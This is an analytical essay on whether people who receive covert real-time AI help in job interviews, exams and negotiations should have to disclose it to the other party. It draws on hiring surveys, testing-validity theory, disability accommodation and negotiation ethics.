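# Should Real-Time AI Assistance in Conversations Have to Be Disclosed to the Other Party?

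## What live AI assistance is and what there would be to disclose

Live AI assistance is AI output that reaches one participant during a conversation and can shape what that person says next. A job candidate on a video call may see a suggested answer beside the interviewer's face, or a salesperson may see a suggested reply to a customer's objection. Such help is covert when the other party to the conversation does not know about it and nobody has told them. Products made for this purpose spread quickly from 2025, at first among software engineers looking for jobs, and raised the question of whether the assisted person should have to disclose the help. A disclosure duty is an obligation to tell the other party, whether it comes from a statute, a contract or a profession's rules.

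With live AI assistance, a person speaks in their own voice and is responsible for what they say, but the other party cannot tell how much of it the speaker thought of. This differs from talking to a chatbot, where someone may want to know that no human is there.

### How the software works

Most of these products work the same way. The software captures the call's audio, or images of the screen when a question arrives in writing. Speech recognition turns the audio into text. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then writes a reply using that text and anything the user loaded beforehand, such as a résumé or a price list. The reply appears on a screen or comes through an earpiece, and the user decides what to say aloud. *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026) describes candidates reading from a phone, a second monitor or a translucent window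 laid over the video call.

In *The Interviewer's Perspective*, Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026) describe ProbeAssist, a prototype they built to help researchers who interview people for their studies. Before the call, the researcher uploads the interview guide and the aims of the study. During the call, the program streams the audio to an OpenAI model, which transcribes it, checks the transcript against the guide and suggests what to ask next. The suggestions appear to the right of the video on the researcher's screen, while the interviewee sees an ordinary video call.

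These tools are usable only if they respond quickly. Journalists who tried Cluely, the best-known product, in its early months waited 5 to 90 seconds for a suggestion. Waits were much shorter in an August 2026 test for Yangcheng Evening News' *面试时可3秒作答、窗口“隐身”！AI“枪手”潜入招聘考场* (2026). Two reporters from the Guangzhou paper played candidate and interviewer on a video call and timed a Chinese interview assistant. It began writing an answer about three seconds after the question ended, and took about as long on further questions. When the interviewer asked the candidate to share their screen, the answer window stayed visible to the candidate but didn't appear in the shared image. A phone app, used on a phone standing in front of the computer screen, also took about three seconds, and the candidate could keep reading from it with both hands raised. Prices ranged from some tens of yuan to a little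 over a hundred.

This was an informal test with easy questions (one was about the skills a social media job requires), and the three seconds covers only the time until the answer starts. But a candidate can begin reading while the model writes the rest.

A disclosure could concern what the software captures or what it prompts the speaker to say. The software captures the other party's voice and often sends it to a company they have no dealings with. The other party also hears words that the speaker may not have thought of. One can happen without the other, since a program that only takes notes captures the whole conversation without prompting the speaker.

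### From Interview Coder to Cluely

Covert assistance became a public subject largely through Interview Coder, a desktop program built by Chungin "Roy" Lee, a second-year student at Columbia University. Lee told NBC Connecticut that he built it in four days. The program took screenshots of the programming puzzles that technology companies set in interviews and returned solutions. Lee used it in an interview for an Amazon internship and put the recording on YouTube. Amazon made him an offer, which he rejected, according to Gizmodo's *A student used AI to beat Amazon's brutal technical interview*, while Rumage reports that Amazon revoked it. Lee and his co-founder, Neel Shanmugam, argued that such puzzles had nothing to do with a developer's real work. Columbia suspended Lee at the end of March 2025, and both founders then dropped out.

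In April 2025 the program became Cluely, with $5.3 million from investors and a much wider purpose. Morris (2025), in *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool*, reported that the company offered help with "cheating" on everything from exams to sales calls for $20 a month, through a window the other party could not see. The company's slogan was "cheat on everything," and a launch video showed Lee on a date while an overlay fed him facts about the woman and coached him on how to talk to her. He later said that dates were not a real use. Kim, Torenberg and Lee (2025), in *Building Cluely*, a page from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, present viral videos and divisive product launches as Cluely's way of growing, so the early claims about what the product could do are best read as advertising.

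The founders' manifesto argued that new technology always feels like cheating at first, but people get used to it, and once everyone uses it, it no longer counts as cheating. Lee repeated the prediction in an interview for 404 Media's *The man who wants AI to help you cheat on everything*. If he were right, there would be nothing to disclose, because the other party would take the help for granted. But universal use makes silence harmless only if the other party knows that everyone uses it, and by then users would have little reason to pay for a window that screen sharing does not show.

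Within three months the company had dropped the slogan and was selling Cluely for meetings, tutoring and note-taking, according to SFist's *Tech Bro Builds App to Cheat on Everything* (2025). Exams and interviews were now uses that were "not endorsed but often discussed." Lee also said, without giving a figure, that most business customers switched off the invisibility feature because of legal risk. If that is true, those customers accepted the assistance but saw concealing it as the danger. TechCrunch's *Why Cluely's Roy Lee isn't sweating cheating detectors* reports that when a program for detecting Cluely appeared, Lee replied that Cluely would probably start prompting users to be more open about using it.

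Cluely always had competitors. Final Round AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, was already selling a teleprompter for interview answers. The Los Angeles Times' *Job seekers turn to AI tools to gain a competitive edge* (2025) reports the company's claim that it had more than a million users in the first weeks of 2025.

### How much help

"Using AI" in a conversation can mean very different amounts of help. The lightest form is preparation beforehand, such as practice questions or a polished résumé, which is not live assistance because it ends before the conversation starts. Captions and translation come next. They show the user what the other party said, as text or in another language, and leave the reply to the user. Note-taking software records and summarizes the conversation, and it affects what the user says only if they look at the notes before the conversation ends. Keyword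 prompts suggest a direction, and the user finds the words. Full scripted answers, which the user can read out, provide the most help.

AI-suggested keywords steered conversations about as often as complete questions did in a study by Liu and colleagues. In the study, 18 people with interviewing experience each conducted three short simulated interviews: one unaided, one with keywords on request and one in which complete questions appeared automatically. They asked an average of 5.8 follow-up questions without help, 9.8 with keywords and 8.7 with complete questions. In both assisted versions, about three of those questions, or roughly a third, came from the AI's suggestions. This is some evidence against requiring disclosure for scripts but not keywords on the ground that people who find their own words are still doing the talking.

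Some of the increase over the unaided interview may come from practice, because the unaided interview always came first. The similarity between keywords and complete questions doesn't have this problem, because the researchers varied the order of the two. However, the keywords came on request and the questions came unasked, so the comparison changes both the form of the help and how it was delivered. The point still applies to job interviews, perhaps more strongly, because a single keyword can be the whole answer when an interviewer asks which algorithm suits a problem.

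Translation also fits the scale badly because the program determines every word while the user supplies all the content.

The other party would learn little from "I am using AI," because it is true both of someone reading captions and of someone reading a script. A useful disclosure would have to include what kind of help the user is getting and whether the software is capturing the other party's speech. In a negotiation, the other party might also want to know what information the software can draw on, which is what the user would least want to reveal.

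### Who uses it

Job candidates who use live AI assistance get most of the attention, but interviewers can use it too, with tools such as ProbeAssist. Cluely has promoted its software for sales calls from the start. In call centres, similar software follows the customer's call and shows the agent suggested replies. The employer usually picks the software, and the agent has little say in whether the customer hears about it, so a duty to disclose would make more sense for the company than for the agent.

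Professionals also disagree about whether they should disclose AI assistance. Liu and colleagues note that researchers studying AI in clinics and classrooms often assume that both people know about the AI. Some research interviewers think disclosure is important, while others worry that it would change how the interviewee behaves and so spoil the data. That worry is reasonable, but interviewers who raise it are also admitting that the interviewee would care.

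### How common covert use is

Nobody has a good measure of how often people secretly use live AI assistance. The few surveys that exist are nearly all about hiring, and their headline figures range from 10% to 92%. These figures conflict less than the range suggests, because the surveys count different things.

The figure for American workers comes from a survey of 3,617 professionals by Blind, an app on which employees talk anonymously about their workplaces. Of these, 20% said they had secretly used AI tools during job interviews, and 55% agreed that doing so had become the norm, according to HCAMag's *1 in 5 employees admit to using AI in job interviews*. "Secretly" is close to what covert means here, and anonymity helps with candour. But users of one app don't necessarily represent the American workforce. The 20% also doesn't measure how many interviews are affected, because a person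 who tried it once counts the same as a person who does it every time.

Other self-reports are lower. Prospects Luminate reported that one in ten students in the 2025 Prospects Early Careers Survey had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. The British survey had more than 4,000 respondents, according to *AI and Employability* (Knocks, 2026). Its question combined tests and interviews, so the share for interviews alone can be no larger, and it did not distinguish secret use from permitted use. A press release from the company Gdoc.io, *36% of Job Seekers Use AI in Their Search* (2026), also reported that one in ten had used AI prompts during a live interview, based on a sample of 500 American job seekers.

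Employers give much higher numbers. Britain's Institute of Student Employers (ISE) polls organizations that recruit graduates and apprentices. Its *Graduate jobs stabilise, but AI use disrupts recruitment* (2026) reported that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by candidates, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. That figure covers all kinds of misconduct. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) gives the narrower figure: 66% reported at least one case of a graduate misusing AI in an interview.

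These are percentages of employers, not of candidates, and the difference is enormous. According to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025), the 155 companies in ISE's 2025 poll took on over 31,000 students between them, or about 200 each. Suppose that such a company interviews five people for every one it hires, so 1,000 in all, and that just one interviewee in a thousand uses AI covertly. If the company notices every case, the chance that it has at least one to report is

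1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

The base rate is the share of people in a group who are actually using live AI assistance. Here a base rate of 0.1% is enough for 63% of employers to report a case, and at 1% practically all of them would. Real employers miss some cases and suspect some innocent people, so nobody can calculate the true rate from the share of employers who report a case. The 66% is compatible with almost any share of candidates using assistance, and it does not mean that two thirds of graduates cheat.

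*The Pulse #146* (Orosz, 2025), published in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports a survey of 63 interviewers on interviewing.io, a platform for practice interviews. Eleven worked at startups and 52 at large technology companies such as Google, Meta and Uber. In the large-company group, 81% (about 42 people) had suspected a candidate of cheating with AI during an interview, and 31% (about 16) had caught one. The same caution applies here, because an interviewer needed only one case in any number of interviews to be counted. Either many candidates cheated without being caught or many interviewers suspected people who were merely nervous, and the survey cannot show which.

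In China, a 2026 white paper from the recruitment platform Nowcoder covered employers' views on AI cheating. Yangcheng Evening News reports that 37.8% of more than 800 employers thought it had increased, and 25.9% thought cheating in technical tests and interviews had increased. These figures are impressions of a trend, so they don't show how common cheating is. Nowcoder sells AI monitoring for recruitment tests, which gives it an interest in the subject.

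A count of candidates at a single employer would avoid some of these problems, and Rumage reports one. Henry Kirk, who co-founded an engineering agency, said that more than half of 700 applicants used AI in an online coding test after being explicitly told not to. But the test didn't involve a conversation, and the figure covers only one agency. I read the surveys as suggesting that roughly a tenth to a fifth of the job seekers sampled have had live help in an interview at least once. The surveys can't be used to estimate how common such help is in negotiations or sales calls.

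### Four rules that people confuse

Someone who says that AI help "should be disclosed" may have any of four rules in mind.

- Tell the other party unprompted. The user has to raise the matter, and silence is a breach.
- Answer truthfully when asked. The user may keep quiet but may not lie, so it falls to the other party to think of the question.
- Obtain consent. The user has to tell the other party and then wait for a yes, and the other party can refuse.
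- Do not use it at all. Telling makes no difference, because a candidate who announces that they are reading from a script is still breaking the rule.

Amazon, for example, bans unauthorized tools in job interviews, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that candidates must promise not to use them. Research interviewers who fear that disclosure would spoil their data could accept a duty to answer truthfully if asked, but would object to a duty to volunteer the information.

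Survey questions also blur the difference between disclosing AI use and getting permission for it. The most common misconduct in ISE's 2025 poll, cited by 61% of respondents, was what ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment* describes as the use of AI in interviews "without disclosure or permission." That wording leaves unclear whether a candidate who mentioned the software and carried on without waiting for an answer would count.

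Wang Yanling, a law professor at South China Normal University, told Yangcheng Evening News that a candidate who secretly lets a monitoring-evading tool answer for them acts dishonestly, even if the employer never prohibited AI. In her view, the concealment is wrong in itself, so it is no defence that the employer didn't ask about AI.

### Three cases

Whether she is right, and how far the point extends beyond hiring, depends a good deal on the kind of conversation. Three cases show the differences.

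A candidate is interviewing by video for an engineering job. Software transcribes each question and displays an answer in an overlay, which the candidate reads nearly word for word. The interviewer takes those answers as evidence of what the candidate knows.

A buyer is negotiating the price of a used van over a video call. Software follows the seller's offers and shows the buyer a recommended counter-offer and an estimate of how low the seller will go. The benefit to the seller of being told is less obvious here, because the seller is not testing the buyer's ability and buyers have always been free to take advice from a friend who knows about vans. However, the program is capturing the seller's voice and using the seller's remarks to work out the price.

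A deaf person, or someone working in their second language, may read live captions during an interview or a negotiation and answer in their own words. A ban on AI would exclude them. A duty to disclose the captions up front would make them reveal a disability or a weakness in the language to someone who might hold it against them. The software still captures the other party's speech, just as it does for a candidate who reads out AI-written answers. The same window could also show suggested answers beside the captions, so an interviewer who is told only about captions has to trust that the person isn't using anything else.

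## How hidden help changes what interviews and exams measure

The interviewer in the engineering case hears a good answer and concludes that the candidate knows the subject. That conclusion may be false if software wrote the answer. Researchers who study tests treat this as a problem of validity. Their theory explains fairly exactly what an interviewer or examiner loses by not knowing about live AI assistance, and why some kinds of help, such as captions, usually don't cause this loss.

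### Validity

The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the way people interpret a score for a particular use. The American Educational Research Association produced the book with two other American professional bodies. The construct is whatever the tester wants to measure, such as knowledge of algorithms or spoken English.

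Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give a test score, not to the test itself. He used "score" broadly enough to cover any rating of a performance, including an interviewer's verdict. If a candidate recites a correct sorting algorithm from a hidden AI overlay, the interviewer is right to record that the answer was correct but may well be wrong to conclude that the candidate understands sorting.

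Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in people's scores that comes from something other than the construct, which is the skill or knowledge a test is meant to measure. Messick distinguished irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores. For example, a history student who reads English poorly may get a low mark because of the wording of the questions. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a musician has already practised the piece set for a sight-reading test. Hidden AI help is an extreme case of irrelevant easiness because it can do the task for the candidate, whereas the musician still has to play the piece.

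Holding more interviews doesn't necessarily fix this. Several rounds average out luck, but a candidate can use the same overlay in every round, so the interviewers can all misjudge the candidate in the same way.

How a person arrived at an answer matters only for some interpretations of a score. According to AERA, someone testing mathematical reasoning needs to know that people are reasoning and not following a memorized routine, while in other tests it matters only whether they solved the problem. A client who orders a translation wants a good one and may not care how the translator produced it. In a job interview, by contrast, the employer has no use for the answer itself, such as another solution to a standard programming puzzle, and values it only as evidence about the person who gave it.

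### From an answer to a hiring decision

In papers from 1992 onwards, the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that testers write out their reasoning as a chain of inferences and check each one. For a job interview, the chain looks roughly like this.

1. Scoring: the interviewer hears an answer and rates it.
2. Generalization: the interviewer assumes that the candidate would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
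3. Extrapolation: the interviewer assumes that someone who does well on such questions will do well in the job.
4. Decision: the employer hires the people whose ratings are high enough.

Hidden help makes the inference fail at scoring, because the interviewer may judge the words correctly but credit them to the wrong source. Generalization still holds up well, since a candidate with the same software would do just as well on the next question. More questions of the same kind can therefore make the interviewer more confident without making the judgment more accurate. The employer usually discovers the error at extrapolation, when the new employee has to do something the software can't do for them.

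SHRM Labs' *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* gives an example from Namrata Kamdar, a co-founder of the skills-testing company Testlify. One of its customers hired a person who had passed the customer's earlier tests, spent about a month on onboarding and two more on coaching, and then let the person go. Kamdar blames the tests, which she thinks never measured real skill. This is a vendor's anecdote, and plenty of people who had no help in their interviews also fail in their first three months, but it does show how an employer can lose months on a bad hire when its tests don't measure skill.

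Kane treated most inferences of this kind as presumptions, which hold unless some further fact defeats them. When a candidate answers well, an interviewer can sensibly presume that she probably knows the subject, but the fact that software wrote her answer would defeat that presumption. A disclosure duty would give the interviewer that fact, which they can't reliably get from the answer itself.

### One hundred candidates

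Suppose 100 people apply for a job that 30 of them could do well. Without AI, 80% of the able candidates and 20% of the others pass the interview, which makes 24 able people and 14 others. So 63% of those who pass are able, compared with 30% of all applicants. Choosing from those who pass roughly doubles the employer's chance of picking someone who could do the job well.

Now suppose that 30% of each group use AI, and that 90% of users pass whether they are able or not. The table gives the average results. In its last row, half of the users tell the employer they used AI and the other half claim they had no help.

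| Passes the employer is looking at | Able | Others | Share who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passes, nobody uses AI | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| All passes, 30% use AI covertly | 24.9 | 28.7 | 46% |
| Unassisted passes, all users disclose | 16.8 | 9.8 | 63% |
| Assisted passes, all users disclose | 8.1 | 18.9 | 30% |
| Passes declared unassisted, half of users conceal | 20.85 | 19.25 | 52% |

The shares follow from Bayes' rule. If a is the pass rate of able candidates and b is the pass rate of the others, then

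share able among those who pass = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b).

Suppose 30% of applicants are able. If 80% of them pass and 20% of the others do, 63% of those who pass are able. If the software makes both groups equally likely to pass, only 30% of those who pass are able, the same share as among all applicants, whether the pass rate is 90% or 9%. The employer then learns nothing about an applicant's ability from a pass.

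Disclosure lets the employer tell assisted passes from unassisted ones, though it doesn't make an assisted pass evidence of ability. The employer can trust the 27 or so unassisted passes as much as before, and can interview the 27 assisted candidates again without AI. If the assistance were covert, the employer would have to repeat the interview for all 54.

Partial compliance also helps. If half the users conceal their use, 52% of the passes declared unassisted come from able people, up from 46%. That reverses about a third of the drop from the original 63%. If only one user in ten conceals it, the share is 60%.

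A rate of 30% is higher than surveys of job seekers suggest, since only about a tenth to a fifth of respondents had *ever* had live help in an interview. SHRM Labs reports a higher figure from Fabric, an AI interview platform, which found signs of cheating in 38.5% of nearly 20,000 interviews held between July 2025 and January 2026. But signs of cheating aren't proof, and Fabric has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. If 10% of each group used AI covertly, able people would make up 56% of those who pass, so covert use would still do damage, but less than at 30%.

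The assumption that both groups use AI equally is probably too optimistic, because less able candidates have far more to gain. AI raises their chance of passing from 20% to 90%, but raises able candidates' chance only from 80% to 90%. If 40% of the less able and 10% of the able use it covertly, the share of passing candidates who are able falls to 42%.

AI may not make everyone equally likely to pass, because an able candidate may notice when the software is wrong. If 30% of candidates are able, and 95% of them pass with AI compared with 75% of the others, then about 35% of those who pass are able. For an employer who knows about the help, a pass would then be some evidence of ability, though weak.

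Covert AI use also hurts candidates who don't use it. Suppose the employer has 20 jobs and chooses at random among those who pass. If nobody uses AI, an able candidate has a 42% chance of getting a job. If 30% of each group use it covertly, an able candidate who doesn't use it has a 30% chance, less than the 34% chance of a less able candidate who does.

### The interviewing.io experiment

*How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?* (Mroczka) describes a 2024 experiment that tested this with real interviewers. The practice-interview platform interviewing.io recruited experienced engineers who were looking for jobs, knew ChatGPT fairly well and thought they could cheat without getting caught. The organizers told them to rely on ChatGPT rather than their own skill. The interviewers did not know this and believed the study was about how predictable interviewers' decisions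 are over time.

The organizers ran 37 interviews and excluded five, three because the candidate hadn't really used ChatGPT and two because the question was unsuitable. When interviewers asked questions word for word from LeetCode, a public collection of programming problems, 73% of candidates passed (8 of 11). When they changed the questions slightly, 67% passed (6 of 9). With custom questions that had no counterpart online, 25% passed (3 of 12). The pass rate in ordinary practice interviews on the platform was 53%.

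No interviewer reported suspecting that a candidate had cheated, although the survey afterwards gave them several chances to say so. 72% were confident in their decision, and one thought the candidate was good enough to become an interviewer on the platform. When one candidate did badly because they didn't understand ChatGPT's answer, the interviewer attributed it to lack of practice.

The pass rates are weak evidence about how much ChatGPT helped, because the experiment had no group answering the same questions unaided. The 53% comes from the platform's ordinary users, who mostly get LeetCode-style questions, so the low pass rate on custom questions might mean that ChatGPT was bad at them or that they were harder. Eleven interviews are also too few to establish the difference between 73% and 53%, which Mroczka calls significant. If the true pass rate were 53%, eight or more out of 11 candidates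 would still pass about 16% of the time.

Cheating was also easier to hide than usual. The platform's interviews have sound but no video, the organizers had picked people who were confident they could cheat, and the interviewers had no particular reason to look for it. By 2025, in contrast, most of the big-company interviewers in the platform's own survey had suspected somebody of cheating. None of the 32 interviews raised suspicion, but with a sample that small, the true rate of suspicion under the same conditions could still be as high as about 9%.

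The result for custom questions is now the most outdated. In one example, candidates received a short chat log and had to find the user with the median contribution score after excluding everyone below a threshold. Current models solve such problems easily and begin answering within seconds. Mroczka advised companies to switch to custom questions immediately and expected some to return to in-person interviews, but custom questions alone would offer little protection now. The result for interviewers' confidence is probably less outdated, because their confidence depended on what they could hear, not on how good the model was.

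### When the job itself uses AI

Many candidates would say that an interview without AI measures the wrong thing, because engineers use AI at work every day and will never have to do the job without it. On this view, the interview should measure how well a person works with AI, and hidden help makes it more accurate.

Messick provides some support for this. He allowed that if a tester cares only about predicting later performance, and that performance also requires reading skill, differences in reading skill are relevant and belong in the score. Likewise, if good engineers have to use AI well, an employer should want to know which candidates do.

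*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) proposes building interviews from the job's actual tasks and letting candidates use their normal tools. The proposal responds to a survey of 911 people from online software-engineering communities and an analysis of 945 public practice questions. Romaniuk found that most of the questions test knowledge that could plausibly be used in an ordinary project, but argues that an interview process can still be invalid if it tests more than the job needs or imposes artificial conditions. The proposal is reasonable as a criticism of how companies interview, but the survey can't establish that interviews with normal tools predict performance better, because it covers only what people remember and believe about interviews.

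Whether the help is legitimate depends first on whether the new employee will have the same help in similar situations at work. A programmer who uses a coding assistant all day can fairly ask to use one in a coding interview. But a consultant may have to answer a client's questions in person, or work with confidential files that cannot be shared with an outside model. An answer from an overlay is then poor evidence of how the consultant's work will go, even if the firm uses AI for everything else.

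The interview also has to distinguish between candidates. If 90% of assisted candidates pass regardless of ability, the employer learns as little from testing "the person with the tool" as from testing the person alone. Ability still matters, because real jobs involve more than interview questions. They include vague requests, long projects and mistakes that somebody has to notice, and people with the same software may differ a great deal in how they handle these. An employer who wants to measure skill with AI needs tasks hard enough to show those differences. Easy questions answered with a covert overlay don't show them. SHRM Labs accepts that candidates will use AI on the job, and says that employers need to distinguish people who can think with these tools from people who use them to fake thinking.

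Even a bad interview doesn't justify covert help. Cluely's founders may be right that programming puzzles have little to do with a developer's work. Suppose 30% of applicants are able, and the puzzles are so poor that 60% of able applicants and 40% of the others pass. Then 39% of those who pass are able, so the employer still learns a little. A candidate who reads out the software's solution gives the employer less information. If the puzzles are a bad test, that is a reason to change the test, and candidates can argue for that openly.

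Hidden help also makes candidates harder to compare. Suppose Ana answers unaided and gets a 6, while Ben answers with AI and gets an 8. If the employer wants to know how well people work with AI, Ana's 6 underestimates her, because nobody has seen what she can do with the same software. If the employer wants to know how well people work alone, Ben's 8 overestimates him. The employer can't rank them on either basis without knowing who had help. Romaniuk cites reviews which found that structured interviews, where questions and scoring are standardized, can improve reliability and make candidates easier to compare. Covert help undoes some of those benefits. The use of AI on the job may therefore justify allowing it in the interview, but it doesn't justify hiding it. Disclosure is unnecessary only if everyone has the same tool and the employer knows it, for instance because the employer provides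 it.

Defenders of AI help often compare it to the calculator, which teachers once resisted and many exams now allow. Whether a calculator is fair depends on what the exam is for. It defeats the purpose of a long division test, but in a physics exam it mostly saves time on arithmetic that isn't being tested. The examiner also knows which step the calculator performs, can set questions accordingly and can let everyone bring one. An AI assistant can recognize the problem, choose the method, carry it out and word the explanation, and the examiner doesn't know which of these the candidate did. The calculator is a precedent for deciding openly what help to allow, so it doesn't justify using help secretly.

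### Why exams are different

If an interviewer learns that a candidate is using AI and decides to carry on, the employer bears most of the consequences of a mistake. But many of the people who rely on an exam result are not present at the exam. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the bodies behind the testing standards, lists some of them in its *Position Statement on Test Security* (2019): members of the public whom licensing exams protect, employers who hire based on test results, and people competing for jobs. A patient, for example, relies on a doctor's licence and can't ask how the doctor got through an oral exam ten years earlier. The examiner has no authority to accept that risk for the patient.

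NCME also counts cuing, or guiding an examinee to the correct response during the test, as a security violation. The statement is older than current AI assistants, but live AI assistance in an oral exam is very close to cuing, with software instead of a person guiding the examinee.

Hidden help also affects other examinees, in ways that depend on the exam. *Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) discusses an objection to the common claim that cheating gives students an unfair advantage: if a university grades everyone against a fixed standard, one student's undeserved high mark doesn't lower anyone else's. The harm comes later, when students who graduate without the required abilities devalue their classmates' degrees. When places or prizes are limited, as with a scholarship, cheating harms rivals directly.

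If the rules forbid AI, admitting to its use doesn't make an examinee's pass valid. In the example of the 100 candidates, only 30% of disclosed assisted passes belong to able people, so a licensing board that accepted those passes would give seven in ten of the licences to people who aren't competent. Admitting the help is honest and stops the board from issuing a false certificate, but it doesn't show that the person is competent, so the examinee has to take the exam again. In an oral exam, there is good reason to speak up early, because the examiner may be able to have the software closed and ask new questions on the spot.

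Hidden help changes what an exam measures whether or not the examinee meant to cheat. Dawson and colleagues suggest treating cheating as one threat to validity among others, without moralizing. The score of an examinee who misread the rules is no more valid than the score of one who set out to deceive the examiner. A university might punish the two very differently, but it shouldn't certify either. For exams, then, the rule about what help is allowed matters more than a disclosure duty. Disclosure is useful where an exam permits some AI use, because the examiner needs to know what the examinee did alone.

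AI use outside the exam room also affects what exam scores can predict. For example, universities use speaking tests to admit foreign students. Those students may have captions and translation in every lecture, so their unaided English predicts their success at university less well than it once did. The score still measures their unaided English, so the university can draw narrower conclusions from it, or add a second test in which everyone has the same assistant. If some examinees use hidden help, the university can't do either properly, because its scores mix aided and unaided performance.

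### Disability and language

A ban on all live assistance would also make some scores less valid. Dawson and colleagues warn that measures against cheating can do this when they make assessments less inclusive. A deaf engineer who can't hear the questions will do badly in an interview about databases, and the low rating won't measure their knowledge of the subject. Captions remove this difficulty, which is irrelevant to the skill being tested.

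*Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Lovett, 2023) offers a useful way to decide which help to allow. It separates target skills, which the tester wants to measure, from access skills, which a person needs in order to take part. An accommodation should make up for a missing access skill but never for a missing target skill. Captions are therefore fair in the database interview, where hearing is an access skill and knowledge of databases is the target. In a test of English listening, they would be unfair because understanding speech is the target and captions would give away the answers.

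The testing standards call a change an accommodation if scores remain comparable and a modification if they don't. Lovett adds that in practice it is often unclear whether comparability survives. Five questions, which Lovett adapts from the measurement specialist S. E. Phillips, help with the decision:

- Does the change alter the statistical properties of the test?
- Does it compromise the measurement of target skills?
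- Would it also raise the scores of people without a disability?
- Could the person adapt to the standard conditions?
- Is the process for deciding who gets the change itself reliable and valid?

Asking whether an aid would also help people without a disability separates captions from scripted answers quite well. Captions do little for someone who hears well and speaks the language fluently, while a scripted answer helps almost anyone. If an aid helps everyone, it may be supplying the skill being tested. There are exceptions, because extra time may help everyone on a test that isn't meant to measure speed, and then the tester could give everyone more time.

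Similarly, a Portuguese-speaking accountant may know the subject thoroughly but struggle to follow an interview in English. If the job is in Portuguese, translation removes an irrelevant difficulty. But if the accountant will spend the day on the phone with English-speaking clients, the employer also needs to measure their English, unless it will provide translation at work too.

Keyword prompts are harder to classify. Lovett counts recalling learned information under time pressure as an access skill for an exam in psychometrics, the theory of mental measurement, so a candidate with a memory impairment might reasonably ask for prompts. But the prompts may also supply the target skill. Prompts from notes the candidate wrote beforehand would usually be easier to defend than prompts a model generates in response to the question. Even those notes would defeat the purpose if the interviewer wanted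 to find out what the candidate remembers.

The organizer, such as a human resources department or an exam board, needs to know enough about an accommodation to check that the software gives only the agreed help. The assessor, who rates the answers, usually needs to know much less. If captions leave the target skill untouched, the assessor can interpret the score in the ordinary way, and disclosing the captions would mainly reveal a disability, which might bias the rating. Lovett describes "flagging," or marking a score as the result of special conditions, as a problematic solution to the worry that results won't carry over to situations without the accommodation. With a modification, however, the people who use the score need to know what it leaves out. A note such as "This result does not cover listening" gives them that information without revealing a diagnosis.

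Telling only the organizer also deals with the risk that the window shows answers beside the captions. The organizer can supply the captioning software or inspect the candidate's own, so the assessor doesn't have to rely on the candidate's word. In a small company, the organizer and the interviewer may be the same person, in which case telling only the organizer doesn't protect the candidate.

Formal approval is harder for some people to get than for others. Lovett cites a 2019 New York Times report on American school students with Section 504 plans, which set out accommodations for a disability. In the richest 1% of schools, 5.8% of students had a plan, compared with 1.5% in the poorest 1%. If job candidates needed expensive paperwork before they could use captions, the wealthiest would get it most easily, and others might use captions covertly or go without.

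Captioning software also processes the interviewer's voice, so the interviewer has a reason to know about it apart from scoring. If the organizer turns captions on in every interview and tells everyone, interviewers will know that software is transcribing the conversation but not which candidates need it.

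## Whether silence about an AI adviser is deception in a negotiation

Hidden AI help can spoil an interview or an exam because each tests a person's ability, but the sale of a used van involves no such test. If the buyer reads out a counter-offer that an AI suggested on a screen the seller can't see, the offer is still real, and the seller can accept or reject it. So if the buyer wrongs the seller by not mentioning the AI, it must be because the silence deceives the seller or gives the buyer an unfair advantage.

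### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

According to Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie*, you lie only if you assert something you believe to be false in order to deceive and disadvantage someone. Suppose a buyer is using an AI adviser and the seller asks whether the buyer has any help. "No, I'm working this out myself" is a lie. "I'm alone in the house" may be true, but it is what Sherwood calls paltering, using a true statement to create a false impression. People can also mislead by omission, leaving out something that would change how the listener understands the rest. If the seller never asks and the buyer never mentions the software, the buyer may have withheld that fact without deceiving the seller.

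Most writers on negotiation judge lies more harshly than silence. A liar asks for the listener's trust and then abuses it, while a silent person leaves the listener's beliefs as they were. People can also always avoid lying by saying nothing. A general duty to tell the other party everything useful would be much harder to limit. The buyer would have to reveal their budget and how badly they need a van, which would leave little to negotiate.

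Sherwood accepts that misleading omissions can do as much damage as lies, but leaves them out of his argument mainly to keep it about something clearly identifiable. Wetlaufer (1990), in *The Ethics of Lying in Negotiations*, defined lying much more widely, as any attempt to create a belief that the speaker does not share, including by concealment or omission. He also argued that lawyers need an ethics broader than their professional rules. Under his definition, a buyer who hides the software window so that the seller will go on believing the buyer is unaided has lied, but a buyer who simply doesn't think the software worth mentioning has not.

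### Bluffing and the poker analogy

The best-known defence of deception in business is Albert Carr's 1968 article in the Harvard Business Review. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* reproduces a passage in which Carr wrote that most business bluffing "might be regarded simply as game strategy." Nobody thinks worse of a poker player for bluffing, and Carr thought that business, like poker, had its own ethics, and that the law set the rules of business.

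The poker analogy gives only weak support to the idea that a businessperson who may bluff may also keep quiet about an adviser, even though keeping quiet is milder. Poker players accept that opponents will misrepresent their cards, but not that an opponent will get secret advice during a hand, and online poker sites ban software that gives it. Carr could fairly answer that the law sets the rules of business, and that no general law forbids a van buyer from taking live advice. But that argument rests on the law, and the comparison with poker adds little to it.

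Sherwood also doubts that negotiators consent to deception. If they did, saying so openly would change nothing. But a seller who announced "my boss will not allow a discount, but then perhaps she will" would tell the buyer nothing. A liar wants the other person to believe the lie, at least partly, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement that nobody has to tell the truth. Sherwood adds that expecting lies is different from agreeing to them, and that negotiations affect people who take no part in them, such as patients who pay more for medicine because a drug company overpaid for a packaging machine.

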